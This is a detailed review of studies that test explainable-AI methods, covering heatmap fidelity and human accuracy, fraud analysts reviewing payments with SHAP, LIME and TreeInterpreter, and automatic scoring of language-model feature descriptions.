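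| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Significant fall |
| 100% to 55% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Significant fall |
| 85% to 70% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Significant fall |
| 70% to 55% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No fall as large as .10 |

The first row leaves open whether people tolerate a 15% error. The estimated fall from 100% to 85% is nearly as large as the fall from 85% to 70%, which was significant, and the interval for the first fall includes both no fall and a fall of almost .15. The result is uncertain because scores varied so much at the two highest levels. The researchers planned their sample for a standard deviation of .173, but it was .237 with fully faithful heatmaps. With the spread they observed, they would have needed about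 125 people per group, instead of 51, for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of .066.

Baer and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. A simpler explanation for the levelling-off below 70% is that accuracy was already close to chance and could fall almost no further. If everyone had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about .11, close to the .131 and .125 in the table. An easier task might have shown a further drop from 70% to 55%.

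### Why faithful heatmaps failed many people

With fully faithful heatmaps, the average score was .690, but participants fell into two groups. 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, and many of the rest were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above .75. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

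Baer and colleagues say that their data can't explain why so many people failed with correct heatmaps, but the design suggests some reasons. As with the foxes, the heatmap showed people where to look, but they had to work out what mattered there, with only 20 training graphs to learn from. Asked what pattern the AI used, 31 of the 51 named something wrong, such as the overall trend of the line or the position of the coloured region. Another six found no pattern or described only the colours. The random line could also mask a peak or valley, so some graphs may have been ambiguous even for someone who knew the rule. Since the study ran online, some participants may not have tried very hard.

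Some people also predicted well without being able to explain how. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two gave none. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, which is plausible because the shapes were unlabelled wavy lines.

Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed the problem. 40% of participants at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although participants performed barely better than chance at both levels. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed.

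The experiment measured fidelity and accuracy but not interpretation time. The paper gives only a median of 12 minutes and 18 seconds for the whole session, with no breakdown by fidelity level. A less faithful heatmap might slow people down if they search for a pattern that isn't there, or speed them up if they give up and guess. The experiment also had no control condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether a heatmap with 70% overlap is useless or worse than none.

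### Large and small losses of fidelity

Fidelity scores did not predict how well people did in the image-classifier study, but lower fidelity made people do worse in the line-graph experiment. Both results can be true if the published methods are fairly close in fidelity and people notice only large differences.

A rough calculation shows that a small difference would be hard to detect. Between 100% and 70% overlap, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point for each point of overlap lost. If the fall was steady, two methods five points apart in overlap would differ by about 2.4 percentage points in human agreement. If scores were as spread out as those in the line-graph experiment, detecting that difference reliably would take more than 800 people per method. Colin and colleagues had about 30. Human agreement in their husky task ranged from 66% with Saliency to 82% with Grad-CAM, so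 differences in format could easily have hidden a small benefit from fidelity.

The weak point in this reconciliation is that overlap with a known region and deletion scores are different measures, and nobody has worked out how many points of one correspond to a given change in the other. Baer and colleagues think differences of 15 points are plausible between real methods, but their experiment does not establish whether a loss of that size from perfect fidelity matters. Their task also required people to learn a rule from the heatmaps. Someone who already knew to look for peaks and valleys might cope well with a slightly misplaced region.

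Other evidence on large losses supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, reviewed by Baer and colleagues, deliberately misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Colin and colleagues tested a heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the model. Its Utility was 0.95 for huskies, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes. They take this to mean that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which fits the results of two of their three tasks.

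A fidelity score is therefore more useful for rejecting bad heatmaps than for choosing among good ones. If one method scores slightly higher than another on deletion, a developer has little reason to expect that people will do better with the higher-scoring one.

### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Automatic scores for counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. These explanations describe a change to the input that would change the model's output, such as "with an income of 35,000, the model would have approved the loan". In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations for models that predicted heart disease, obesity levels and whether mushrooms were poisonous. They compared the ratings with seven automatic scores, such as the number of features changed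 and the distance between the original and altered inputs.

Of the seven scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall ratings across the 85 explanations. It measures whether the altered input is closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Within each data set, the correlations differed in size and even in direction. Combining the scores did not help much, and linear models based on them generally predicted ratings worse than guessing the average.

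The direction of the one overall correlation is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they used the raw numbers, explanations with higher trust scores tended to receive worse ratings.

The study measured opinions and did not test or time people as they used the explanations. One reason to be cautious about such ratings is that, in the line-graph experiment, over a third of the participants with the least faithful heatmaps believed they understood the AI.

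## Fraud analysts reviewing real cases

Most participants in the studies so far were students or online workers doing simplified tasks. In fraud detection, researchers can test explanations with professionals working on their own cases. A model scores each card payment for its risk of fraud, the system approves the safest payments and blocks the riskiest, and human analysts decide on the ones in between. Analysts have to be quick as well as accurate, so an explanation that slows them down has a drawback.

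Researchers from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, took part in three studies in which fraud analysts reviewed real cases. The latest, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), measured both fidelity and decision time for eight versions of SHAP. The two earlier studies timed analysts but did not calculate fidelity.

### Eight ways to leave out a feature

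SHAP's calculation requires the model's output when some features are absent, so each absent feature needs a replacement value, as in a deletion test. Let S be the set of features that are present, d the total number of features and f the model. Then

v(S) = average of f(x), keeping the features in S and replacing the rest

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and φᵢ is that feature's contribution. All eight variants use the second formula and differ only in the values that replace the absent features.

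| Variant | What replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average value |
| Uniform | A random value from the feature's range, with all values equally likely |
| Marginal | Values taken together from one random record in the data |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature, as if from different records |
| Conditional | Values from records that resemble this case in the features still present |
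| Counterfactual | Values from an altered version of the case that reaches a different output |
| Filtered conditional | Values from records whose model output falls in a chosen range |

The choice of baseline can produce very different Shapley values for the same payment and model, all of them correct. In an invented example, a model gives a payment a risk of 0.7 if the amount is over $500 and the account is less than 30 days old, and 0.1 otherwise. A customer with a two-day-old account spends $900. With a mean baseline of $80 and 400 days, replacing either feature with its baseline value lowers the risk to 0.1, so amount and account age each get a contribution of 0.3. With a zero baseline, an "absent" account age becomes zero days, which the model still treats as a new account. Replacing the age therefore changes nothing, so the amount gets 0.6 and the age gets 0.

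Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network for each variant to produce its explanations quickly. They wanted any differences between the variants to come from the definitions, not the software. The networks picked the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation about 90% of the time for the zero baseline and filtered conditional variants, but 63% of the time for conditional and 53% for counterfactual. Any weakness in those last two may therefore come partly from the approximation.

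### How the reviews worked

The 37 participants made 3,735 reviews, about 100 each. Only five were professional fraud analysts, so the results are not purely about fraud analysts, despite the professional setting. Most of the others knew something about machine learning, and 25 of the 37 had experience with Shapley explanations. One of the five data sets contained real card payments. The others covered health risks in pregnancy, German loan applications, home-equity credit and personal income.

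Every participant saw the same screen layout. It showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest contributions, and short sentences generated from those contributions, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case's other feature values. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

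The researchers assigned variants at random without telling participants which one they were seeing. Reviews with no explanation served as the control. The published effects come from regression models that account for differences between people, data sets and cases.

### Fidelity and time for the same explanations

The deletion score in this study tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its probability for the original output. If Hₖ is the entropy of the model's output after removing the top k features, then

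deletion score = 1 − (1/d) Σ (Hₖ − H₀) / (H_d − H₀)

A faithful explanation makes uncertainty rise early, so a lower score is better. For insertion, higher is better.

In the next table, a time of 1.16 means that the median decision took 16% longer than without an explanation. The other human results are odds ratios. Accuracy and confidence are compared with the control, but clarity is compared with the average across all participants, because people in the control had no explanation to rate. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects at the 5% level, based on the published standard errors.

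| Variant | Deletion | Insertion | Median time | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.16* | 1.04 | 0.57* | 1.20 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.11* | 0.84 | 0.79* | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.52* | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58* |
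| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.68* | 1.30* |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49* |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55* |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the slowest median time, and participants called it confusing most often. The counterfactual variant had the worst deletion score, but its median time matched the control's. Across all eight variants, the rank correlation between deletion score and speed is about −0.85, so participants tended to take longer with variants that had better deletion scores.

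Oliveira e Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of variant had no meaningful effect on accuracy or review time. Their text and chart of effects focus on one of three published time estimates, labelled p97.5, which they describe as the time for a "complex case". The appendix doesn't define the labels, but they most likely refer to points in the distribution of decision times, with p2.5 for unusually quick reviews, p50 for the median and p97.5 for unusually slow ones.

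| Variant | Quick reviews (p2.5) | Median (p50) | Slow reviews (p97.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.29* | 1.16* | 1.03 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.17* | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Filtered conditional | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

The zero baseline slowed people down on quick and typical reviews, and its median effect remains statistically significant after correcting for testing eight variants. It made little difference on slow reviews, possibly because the explanation added a roughly fixed number of seconds. Three extra seconds would add 30% to a 10-second review but only 3% to a 100-second one. The researchers published ratios rather than seconds, so we can't confirm this from the table.

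### How far this supports a reversal

Analysts took measurably longer with the variant that had the best deletion score, but this does not show that more faithful variants are slower in general.

The differences in fidelity are small compared with their uncertainty. The zero baseline scored 0.11 with a published margin of 0.08, and the joint-marginal variant scored 0.16 with a margin of 0.10. Most of the differences in median time are also too small to distinguish from zero. A rank correlation does not account for the uncertainty in either measure because it is calculated as if every score were exact.

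The opposite ordering also depends on the choice of fidelity score. The filtered conditional variant ranked sixth on deletion score but first on insertion score, and the rank correlation between insertion score and median speed is only about −0.1. On slow reviews, the correlation between deletion score and speed is also close to zero.

The deletion test may also have favoured the zero baseline. The paper does not state what value the researchers replaced the removed features with. If they used zero, the zero baseline had an advantage because the test represented absent features the same way it did.

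Clarity ratings are also a poor proxy for review time. Participants rated joint-marginal explanations the clearest, but these explanations made quick reviews 17% longer. They often found filtered conditional explanations confusing but were not noticeably slower with them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether automatic scores predicted clarity and confidence in individual reviews and found no positive relation. They did not report the same test for decision time, but they released the review data, so other researchers could run it.

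### More confidence but no more accuracy

Three variants (conditional, counterfactual and mean baseline) raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. If 40% of reviews without an explanation had a "strong" rating, a 58% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 51%. The odds of a correct decision with these variants were within 5% of the control's.

Accuracy may still have changed by an amount too small for this study to detect. For the zero baseline, the published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5 for the odds ratio. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with the zero baseline could be from 68% to 82%.

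The researchers describe the extra confidence as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The concern is reasonable, but higher confidence alone does not show that people accepted more wrong outputs, since participants may have been underconfident to begin with. Counting how often they followed the model's mistakes would test this more directly, as would the trust coefficient that Schmidt and Biessmann used for highlighted words.

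Confidence was also lower when an explanation was sparser, meaning that its weight was concentrated on fewer features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against the common assumption among designers that sparse explanations are easier to understand. But the screen always showed four features, so participants had just as much to read when an explanation was sparser. They saw a chart with one or two long bars and some short ones, which may have looked like weak evidence for a decision. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether people prefer a list of four features to a list of twenty.

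The case mattered more than the variant. The median decision took longer when the model was uncertain, and people got faster as they reviewed more cases. The median review took professional analysts about 12% less time than other participants, but the analysts were not significantly more accurate.

### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

The earlier studies used only professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts reviewed an online retailer's payments. They first saw only the details of each payment, then also the model's risk score, and finally the score with an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits each feature with the change in output at the splits that use it.

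The researchers chose payments that were hard for the model to classify, and sampled them so that about half were fraudulent. The last column below, calculated from their published error rates, shows what accuracy would have been if only 15% of payments had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed the same.

| Information shown | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Seconds | Accuracy at 15% fraud (%) |
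|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0 | 35.9 | 59.5 | 77.0 |
| + score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | 72.1 |
| + score and LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 50.3 | 80.5 |
| + score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 43.0 | 78.1 |
| + score and SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 45.7 | 79.5 |

The score made analysts about 15 seconds faster but less accurate. Adding an explanation seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but this gain was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues used a 10% significance level throughout, which is more lenient than usual. They concluded that analysts face a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

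Accuracy fell from 62% to 51% partly because the sample for the second condition happened to contain more fraud. The published rates imply that 46% of payments in the first condition were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the second. Analysts approved most payments, so they made more mistakes when more of the payments were fraudulent. With an equal share of fraud in both conditions, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 percentage points instead of 11.

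Analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME or SHAP, and they also rated it most favourably. LIME was the slowest, and analysts were least likely to agree that it helped them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues think LIME's repetitiveness put analysts off. One feature appeared in almost 90% of its explanations, and reading the same reason repeatedly helps an analyst little, even if it is faithful to the model. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45% of its explanations.

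### Replacing accuracy with money

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the experiment with the same retailer, the same three analysts and the same explanation methods, but made it more like the analysts' real work. About 15% of payments were fraudulent, as in the cases analysts normally review, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague instead of deciding. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

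They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. They estimated that a legitimate payment brings the retailer four times its amount, counting the customer's future purchases. By their estimates, blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its amount on average, because some customers pay another way or return later, and approving a fraudulent one costs three times its amount.

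Two analysts with the same accuracy can therefore have very different regret. Suppose each reviews the same ten $100 payments, eight of them legitimate, so that the possible revenue is $3,200. Each makes two mistakes. The analyst who blocks two legitimate payments loses $160, a regret of 5%. The analyst who blocks one legitimate payment and approves one fraudulent payment loses $380, a regret of about 12%.

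Two further conditions tested whether any list of reasons would have the same effect. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed useless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

The published times include a 600-second penalty for every payment an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The last column shows the times without this penalty, assuming that the researchers added it to the analyst's own time.

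| Information shown | Regret (%) | Accuracy (%) | Passed on (%) | Published seconds | Analyst's own seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 5.9 | 79.2 | 44 |
| + score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 51.3 | 38 |
| + score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 3.2 | 67.3 | 48 |
| + score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 2.8 | 65.6 | 49 |
| + score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 2.6 | 57.7 | 42 |
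| + score and random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 1.2 | 56.3 | 49 |
| + score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 1.6 | 62.2 | 53 |

Showing analysts the model's score saved 28 seconds per payment, but about 22 of those seconds came from analysts passing fewer cases on to others. Adding SHAP explanations to the score increased the time by 16 seconds, while adding TreeInterpreter explanations instead increased it by 14. Both increases were statistically significant, and most of the extra time appears to be time the analysts themselves spent reviewing. None of the explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of cases passed on.

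Analysts always saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice may therefore explain part of the time saved by the score in both experiments, but it can't explain why the same analysts slowed down again when explanations appeared.

The order matters more for comparisons between explanations, since SHAP was tested first and the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts were faster with random features than with SHAP because they had learned by then to ignore unhelpful explanations. There may be a simpler reason. The last column shows that the analysts' own times were almost equal, at 48 and 49 seconds, and the published gap arose because they passed on more cases with SHAP.

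Analysts again became more confident without making better decisions. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with payment details alone and 24% with the score. Explanations raised this share by more than 10 percentage points. Explanations that used random or irrelevant features did not raise confidence as much, so analysts could tell that these were poor, but their decisions were about as good as with the other explanations.

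### Why the conclusions differed

Jesus and colleagues presented explanations as partly restoring the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations were useful. Both studies used the same analysts and methods, so the difference in their findings must come from experimental design or chance.

The share of fraud explains some of the difference between the two experiments. In the first, analysts were most accurate with payment details alone. When accuracy is recalculated for 15% fraud, all three explanation methods beat payment details alone, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments with explanations and legitimate payments make up most of the recalculated total. But the score without explanations still gives the lowest accuracy, whereas in the second experiment it raised accuracy by almost 6 points. This remaining difference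 may be due to chance, since the first experiment had only about 200 payments in each condition without explanations.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the choice of control. In both experiments, analysts were faster with explanations than with payment details alone. Jesus and colleagues emphasised this comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead compared explanations with the score alone, which is the right test of what an explanation adds, and the time saving turned into a loss. Jesus and colleagues made that comparison too, but found no significant difference in time or accuracy. (The later paper describes the first experiment's accuracy gain as statistically significant, which is a mistake if it refers to this comparison.)

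The model's score significantly raised analysts' accuracy but barely changed dollar regret. It mainly reduced the number of legitimate payments they blocked, and the retailer loses much more from fraud that gets through. Neither measure showed a benefit from the explanations.

The result also limits what one can infer from forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict a model's output. Fraud analysts already have the score on their screen and need to know when it is wrong. In a longer 2022 version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation with explanations did not predict how well those explanations helped people with a real task.

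After the experiment, the analysts asked for explanations that pointed them to the relevant parts of the screen and showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions. Some later systems turn the weights into sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. Its analysts complained that charts of SHAP values took a long time to interpret, so the developers added summaries written by a language model, with phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows" in place of a variable name and a number. The analysts reported that they could then decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look. The reported speedup still needs to be confirmed by timing the analysts, and the summaries need their own fidelity test because the language model could misstate the SHAP values.

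## Descriptions of language-model features scored by F1

The money-mule system used a language model to put SHAP values into words. Researchers also use language models to describe features inside other language models. They check these descriptions with a fidelity score much like the one in the loan example, but they have rarely measured how long people take to read the descriptions.

In this section, "feature" means a unit inside a language model that is active on some texts and inactive on others, rather than a part of the input as in earlier sections. A single neuron is one such unit, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the model's internal activity with far more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features, and each one tends to respond to a single kind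 of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders with up to hundreds of thousands of features, of which a few dozen were typically active at a time.

Paulo and colleagues used a language model to work out what each new, unnamed feature responds to. The model read 40 short excerpts on which the feature was active, with the active words marked, and wrote a description such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". The researchers estimated that a million descriptions would cost about $200, and the descriptions scored about as well as ones that people wrote.

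### Detection scoring

Detection scoring treats a description as a classifier that separates texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it isn't. It has four steps:

1. Collect held-out excerpts and run the original model on them to record where the feature is active.
2. Give a second model, the scorer, the description and a few of the excerpts, without revealing the recorded activity. Paulo and colleagues showed five excerpts at a time.
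3. Have the scorer answer 1 or 0 for each excerpt, depending on whether it fits the description.
4. Compare the answers with the recorded activity.

Carlson (2025) formalises this in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, as part of a method for analysing survey answers. Precision, recall and F1 work as they did in the loan example, with "active" in place of "deny". Both papers mainly report accuracy, the share of excerpts on which the scorer's answer matches the recorded activity. In one set of tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median description scored about 74%, while randomly assigned descriptions scored 51%. A low score can also come from the scorer's mistakes, so Carlson treats the score as a cautious estimate of how good the description is.

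### Ten excerpts and two descriptions

Suppose a feature is active on text about leftovers (the feature, excerpts and answers in this example are invented). The short description is "Text about food". The long one is "Leftover food that someone stores, eats or throws away, including restaurant food taken home, but not food that someone is cooking or serving".

| Excerpt | Feature active | Answer with short description | Answer with long description |
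|---|---|---|---|
| put the rest of the curry in the fridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ate last night's pizza cold for breakfast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| asked the waiter for a box to take it home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| threw away the rice nobody had finished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| making soup from Sunday's roast chicken | Yes | Yes | No |
| chop two onions and fry them gently | No | Yes | No |
| the waiter brought our starters | No | Yes | No |
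| the train to Leeds was late again | No | No | No |
| interest rates rose by a quarter point | No | No | No |
| she scored twice in the second half | No | No | No |

| Description | Words | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 80% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Long | 23 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The long description has the higher F1 only because two of the inactive excerpts, those on onions and starters, are about food. If the evaluator had drawn unrelated text instead of these two, the short description would have scored 1.00 and the long one would have stayed at 0.89. Paulo and colleagues drew their inactive excerpts at random, and they acknowledge that random samples seldom contain the related but inactive text that would show a description to be too broad. They suggest finding harder excerpts by looking at what similar features respond to.

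F1 also depends on the proportion of active excerpts. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature in their main tests, but most features are active on less than 0.1% of text. Suppose a scorer using one description accepts 90% of active excerpts and 5% of inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, precision is 0.95 and F1 is 0.92. With one active excerpt in every thousand, precision drops to 0.02 and F1 to 0.03, because nearly all of the accepted excerpts are inactive. An F1 score therefore means little without the proportion of active excerpts in the test.

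Accuracy can overrate descriptions of rare features. Carlson counts a description as good if its accuracy is above 0.75, a threshold based on results from Paulo and colleagues. But Carlson's held-out survey answers keep their natural proportions of answers with and without the concept. If a concept appears in fewer than a quarter of them, its description would pass even if the scorer always answered "no", which would give an F1 of zero.

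A description can score higher without being longer. Paulo and colleagues generated two descriptions of a feature that responds to "buffer" and similar words. The first covered only the idea of a protective barrier, while the second also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. Both are about 30 words long, but detection accuracy was 0.74 for the first and 0.93 for the second. They note that current scores don't account for length, and they plan to include it because they believe shorter descriptions are generally more useful.

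### Marked words and predicted strengths

Detection tests whether a description identifies the right excerpts, but not the right words within them. Two other methods test descriptions on individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In fuzzing, the scorer sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the first excerpt above, "rest of the curry" would be a plausible correct marking and "in the" an incorrect one.

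OpenAI researchers introduced simulation for neurons in 2023. In this method, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for 100 excerpts per feature, with the open model Llama 70b as the scorer.

| Method | The scorer judges | Usual score | Cost for 100,000 features |
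|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whole excerpts | Accuracy or F1 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Marked tokens | Accuracy or F1 | $676 |
| Simulation | The strength at every token | Correlation | $3,600 or more |

These methods can give the same description very different scores. One description, of verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked, but 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain one. Another, of web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scorer to identify which part of the link the feature responds to. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was 0.44.

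### Scoring without reading the description

A high score is supposed to mean that the scorer learned something from the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well a simple rule could score without using the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions and their scores.

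Each run had 20 active excerpts and 5 inactive ones. The software had cut most excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest response, so 91% of the active excerpts peaked at the middle token. The marks therefore nearly always included the middle token in active excerpts and almost never did in inactive ones. Chen's rule was to answer "yes" whenever the middle token was marked.

The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active excerpts and the share of inactive excerpts that a scorer classifies correctly. It suits these runs better than F1 because answering "yes" to every excerpt would give an F1 of 0.89 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

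The rule's score of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from what was probably the original code. If the marks on inactive excerpts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models in individual runs would no longer be statistically significant. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and that score doesn't depend on their positions.

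Chen found a different shortcut in OpenAI's simulation data, which lists each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not receive the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut.

The language models don't appear to have relied on the middle token in fuzzing either. Three scorers each saw 11 active excerpts with the middle token unmarked and accepted nine or ten. They also rejected all five inactive excerpts with the middle token marked. This is very little data, and Chen could not determine whether the scorers used the number of marks. The results show that a score of 0.838 is poor evidence for a description, since a rule that ignores the description scores higher, but they don't show that the published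 scores are wrong.

Detection avoids these shortcuts because the excerpts have no marks, but it still requires held-out excerpts. Chen found that in Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, 10 of the 50 active test excerpts for each feature had also been given to the model that wrote the description.

Giving the scorer a description of the wrong feature tests whether it uses the descriptions. Chen did this on new excerpts, cut at random so that the strongest response could fall anywhere in them. A commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones, so it was using the descriptions. Chen recommends publishing the scorer's result next to the score of the best rule that doesn't use descriptions.

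### How stable the preferred description is

Chen also used Jev to choose between descriptions of the same feature. The 49 features had 105 descriptions in total, and most had two. Jev scored the descriptions by simulation on Neuronpedia's excerpts and again on the randomly cut ones. The top-scoring description was the same both times for 36 features and different for the other 13, or 27%.

The type of excerpt may not have caused these changes. When Chen split each set of excerpts in half, different descriptions scored higher on the two halves 25% of the time in one set and 31% in the other. The randomly cut set had only ten excerpts per feature, too few to choose a description reliably. The leftovers example has the same weakness. If the scorer had missed one more active excerpt with the long description, that description's F1 would have dropped to 0.75, below the short description's 0.83.

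These choices relied on simulation scores from one scorer, so the rate could differ for detection F1. The problem extends beyond this scorer, though. As Chen summarises it, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text and the examples drawn from it changed scores more than the autoencoder's design did. A developer who picks a 23-word description over a 3-word one for a few hundredths of F1 should at least repeat the test on fresh excerpts.

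### What people did with the descriptions

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions against about 700 excerpts. The lowest of the four options was for a description unrelated to the text, and the highest was for one that describes the active tokens. The average ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so the automatic scores reflect human judgement to a fair degree. But the raters judged how well a description fit the text, presumably with the active tokens in view, and did not have to use it to predict anything.

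The closest human equivalent of detection comes from work on image models. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed Mechanical Turk workers a description and 15 images at a time and asked them to select the images that matched. In a pilot with clear concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of individual answers were wrong. The main study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs at $0.72 each. Oikarinen and colleagues measured quality by the correlation between people's answers and the neuron's activity.

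They report that people and an automatic score ranked five description methods similarly. Part of this agreement came from the study's method, because the same image-recognition model, SigLIP, produced the automatic score and helped combine people's answers. When the answers were combined without SigLIP, the top method stayed the same for both image models, but the second and third methods swapped places for one model.

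The study also gives some evidence of a trade-off between fidelity and ease of reading. One method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". For one image model, using an average of 4.4 concepts instead of one raised the automatic score from 0.18 to 0.29. Oikarinen and colleagues say that more complex descriptions are usually more accurate but harder to understand. They tested only single-concept descriptions with people, so they didn't measure how much harder the more complex ones are to understand.

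The only timing data come from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), another study of an image model. Participants looked at five images that strongly activated a feature, wrote their own description and then predicted the feature's activity on other images. They took 25 minutes on average for two features, or about 12.5 minutes per feature. Reading a finished description should take far less time, since most of this work was looking for a pattern and rating images.

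The evidence on language-model features covers fidelity and human ratings but not interpretation time. None of these studies timed people reading finished descriptions, and none reported an F1 for descriptions that people had used.

### Reader hours for 10,000 features

An extra minute spent on a description makes little difference for one feature, but autoencoders have thousands of features. The calculation below assumes that reading and judging a description takes 20 seconds if it is short and 90 seconds if it is long.

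| Descriptions read | Hours at 20 seconds each | Hours at 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 250 |
| 131,000 | 728 | 3,275 |

For 10,000 features, reading the long descriptions takes 194 hours more than reading the short ones, or nearly five working weeks for one person. The last row gives the number of features in one autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues used, which covers a single layer of one model. At their prices, generating 10,000 descriptions by machine costs about $2 and detection scoring about $59. A reader paid $20 an hour would cost $1,100 for the short descriptions and $5,000 for the long ones.

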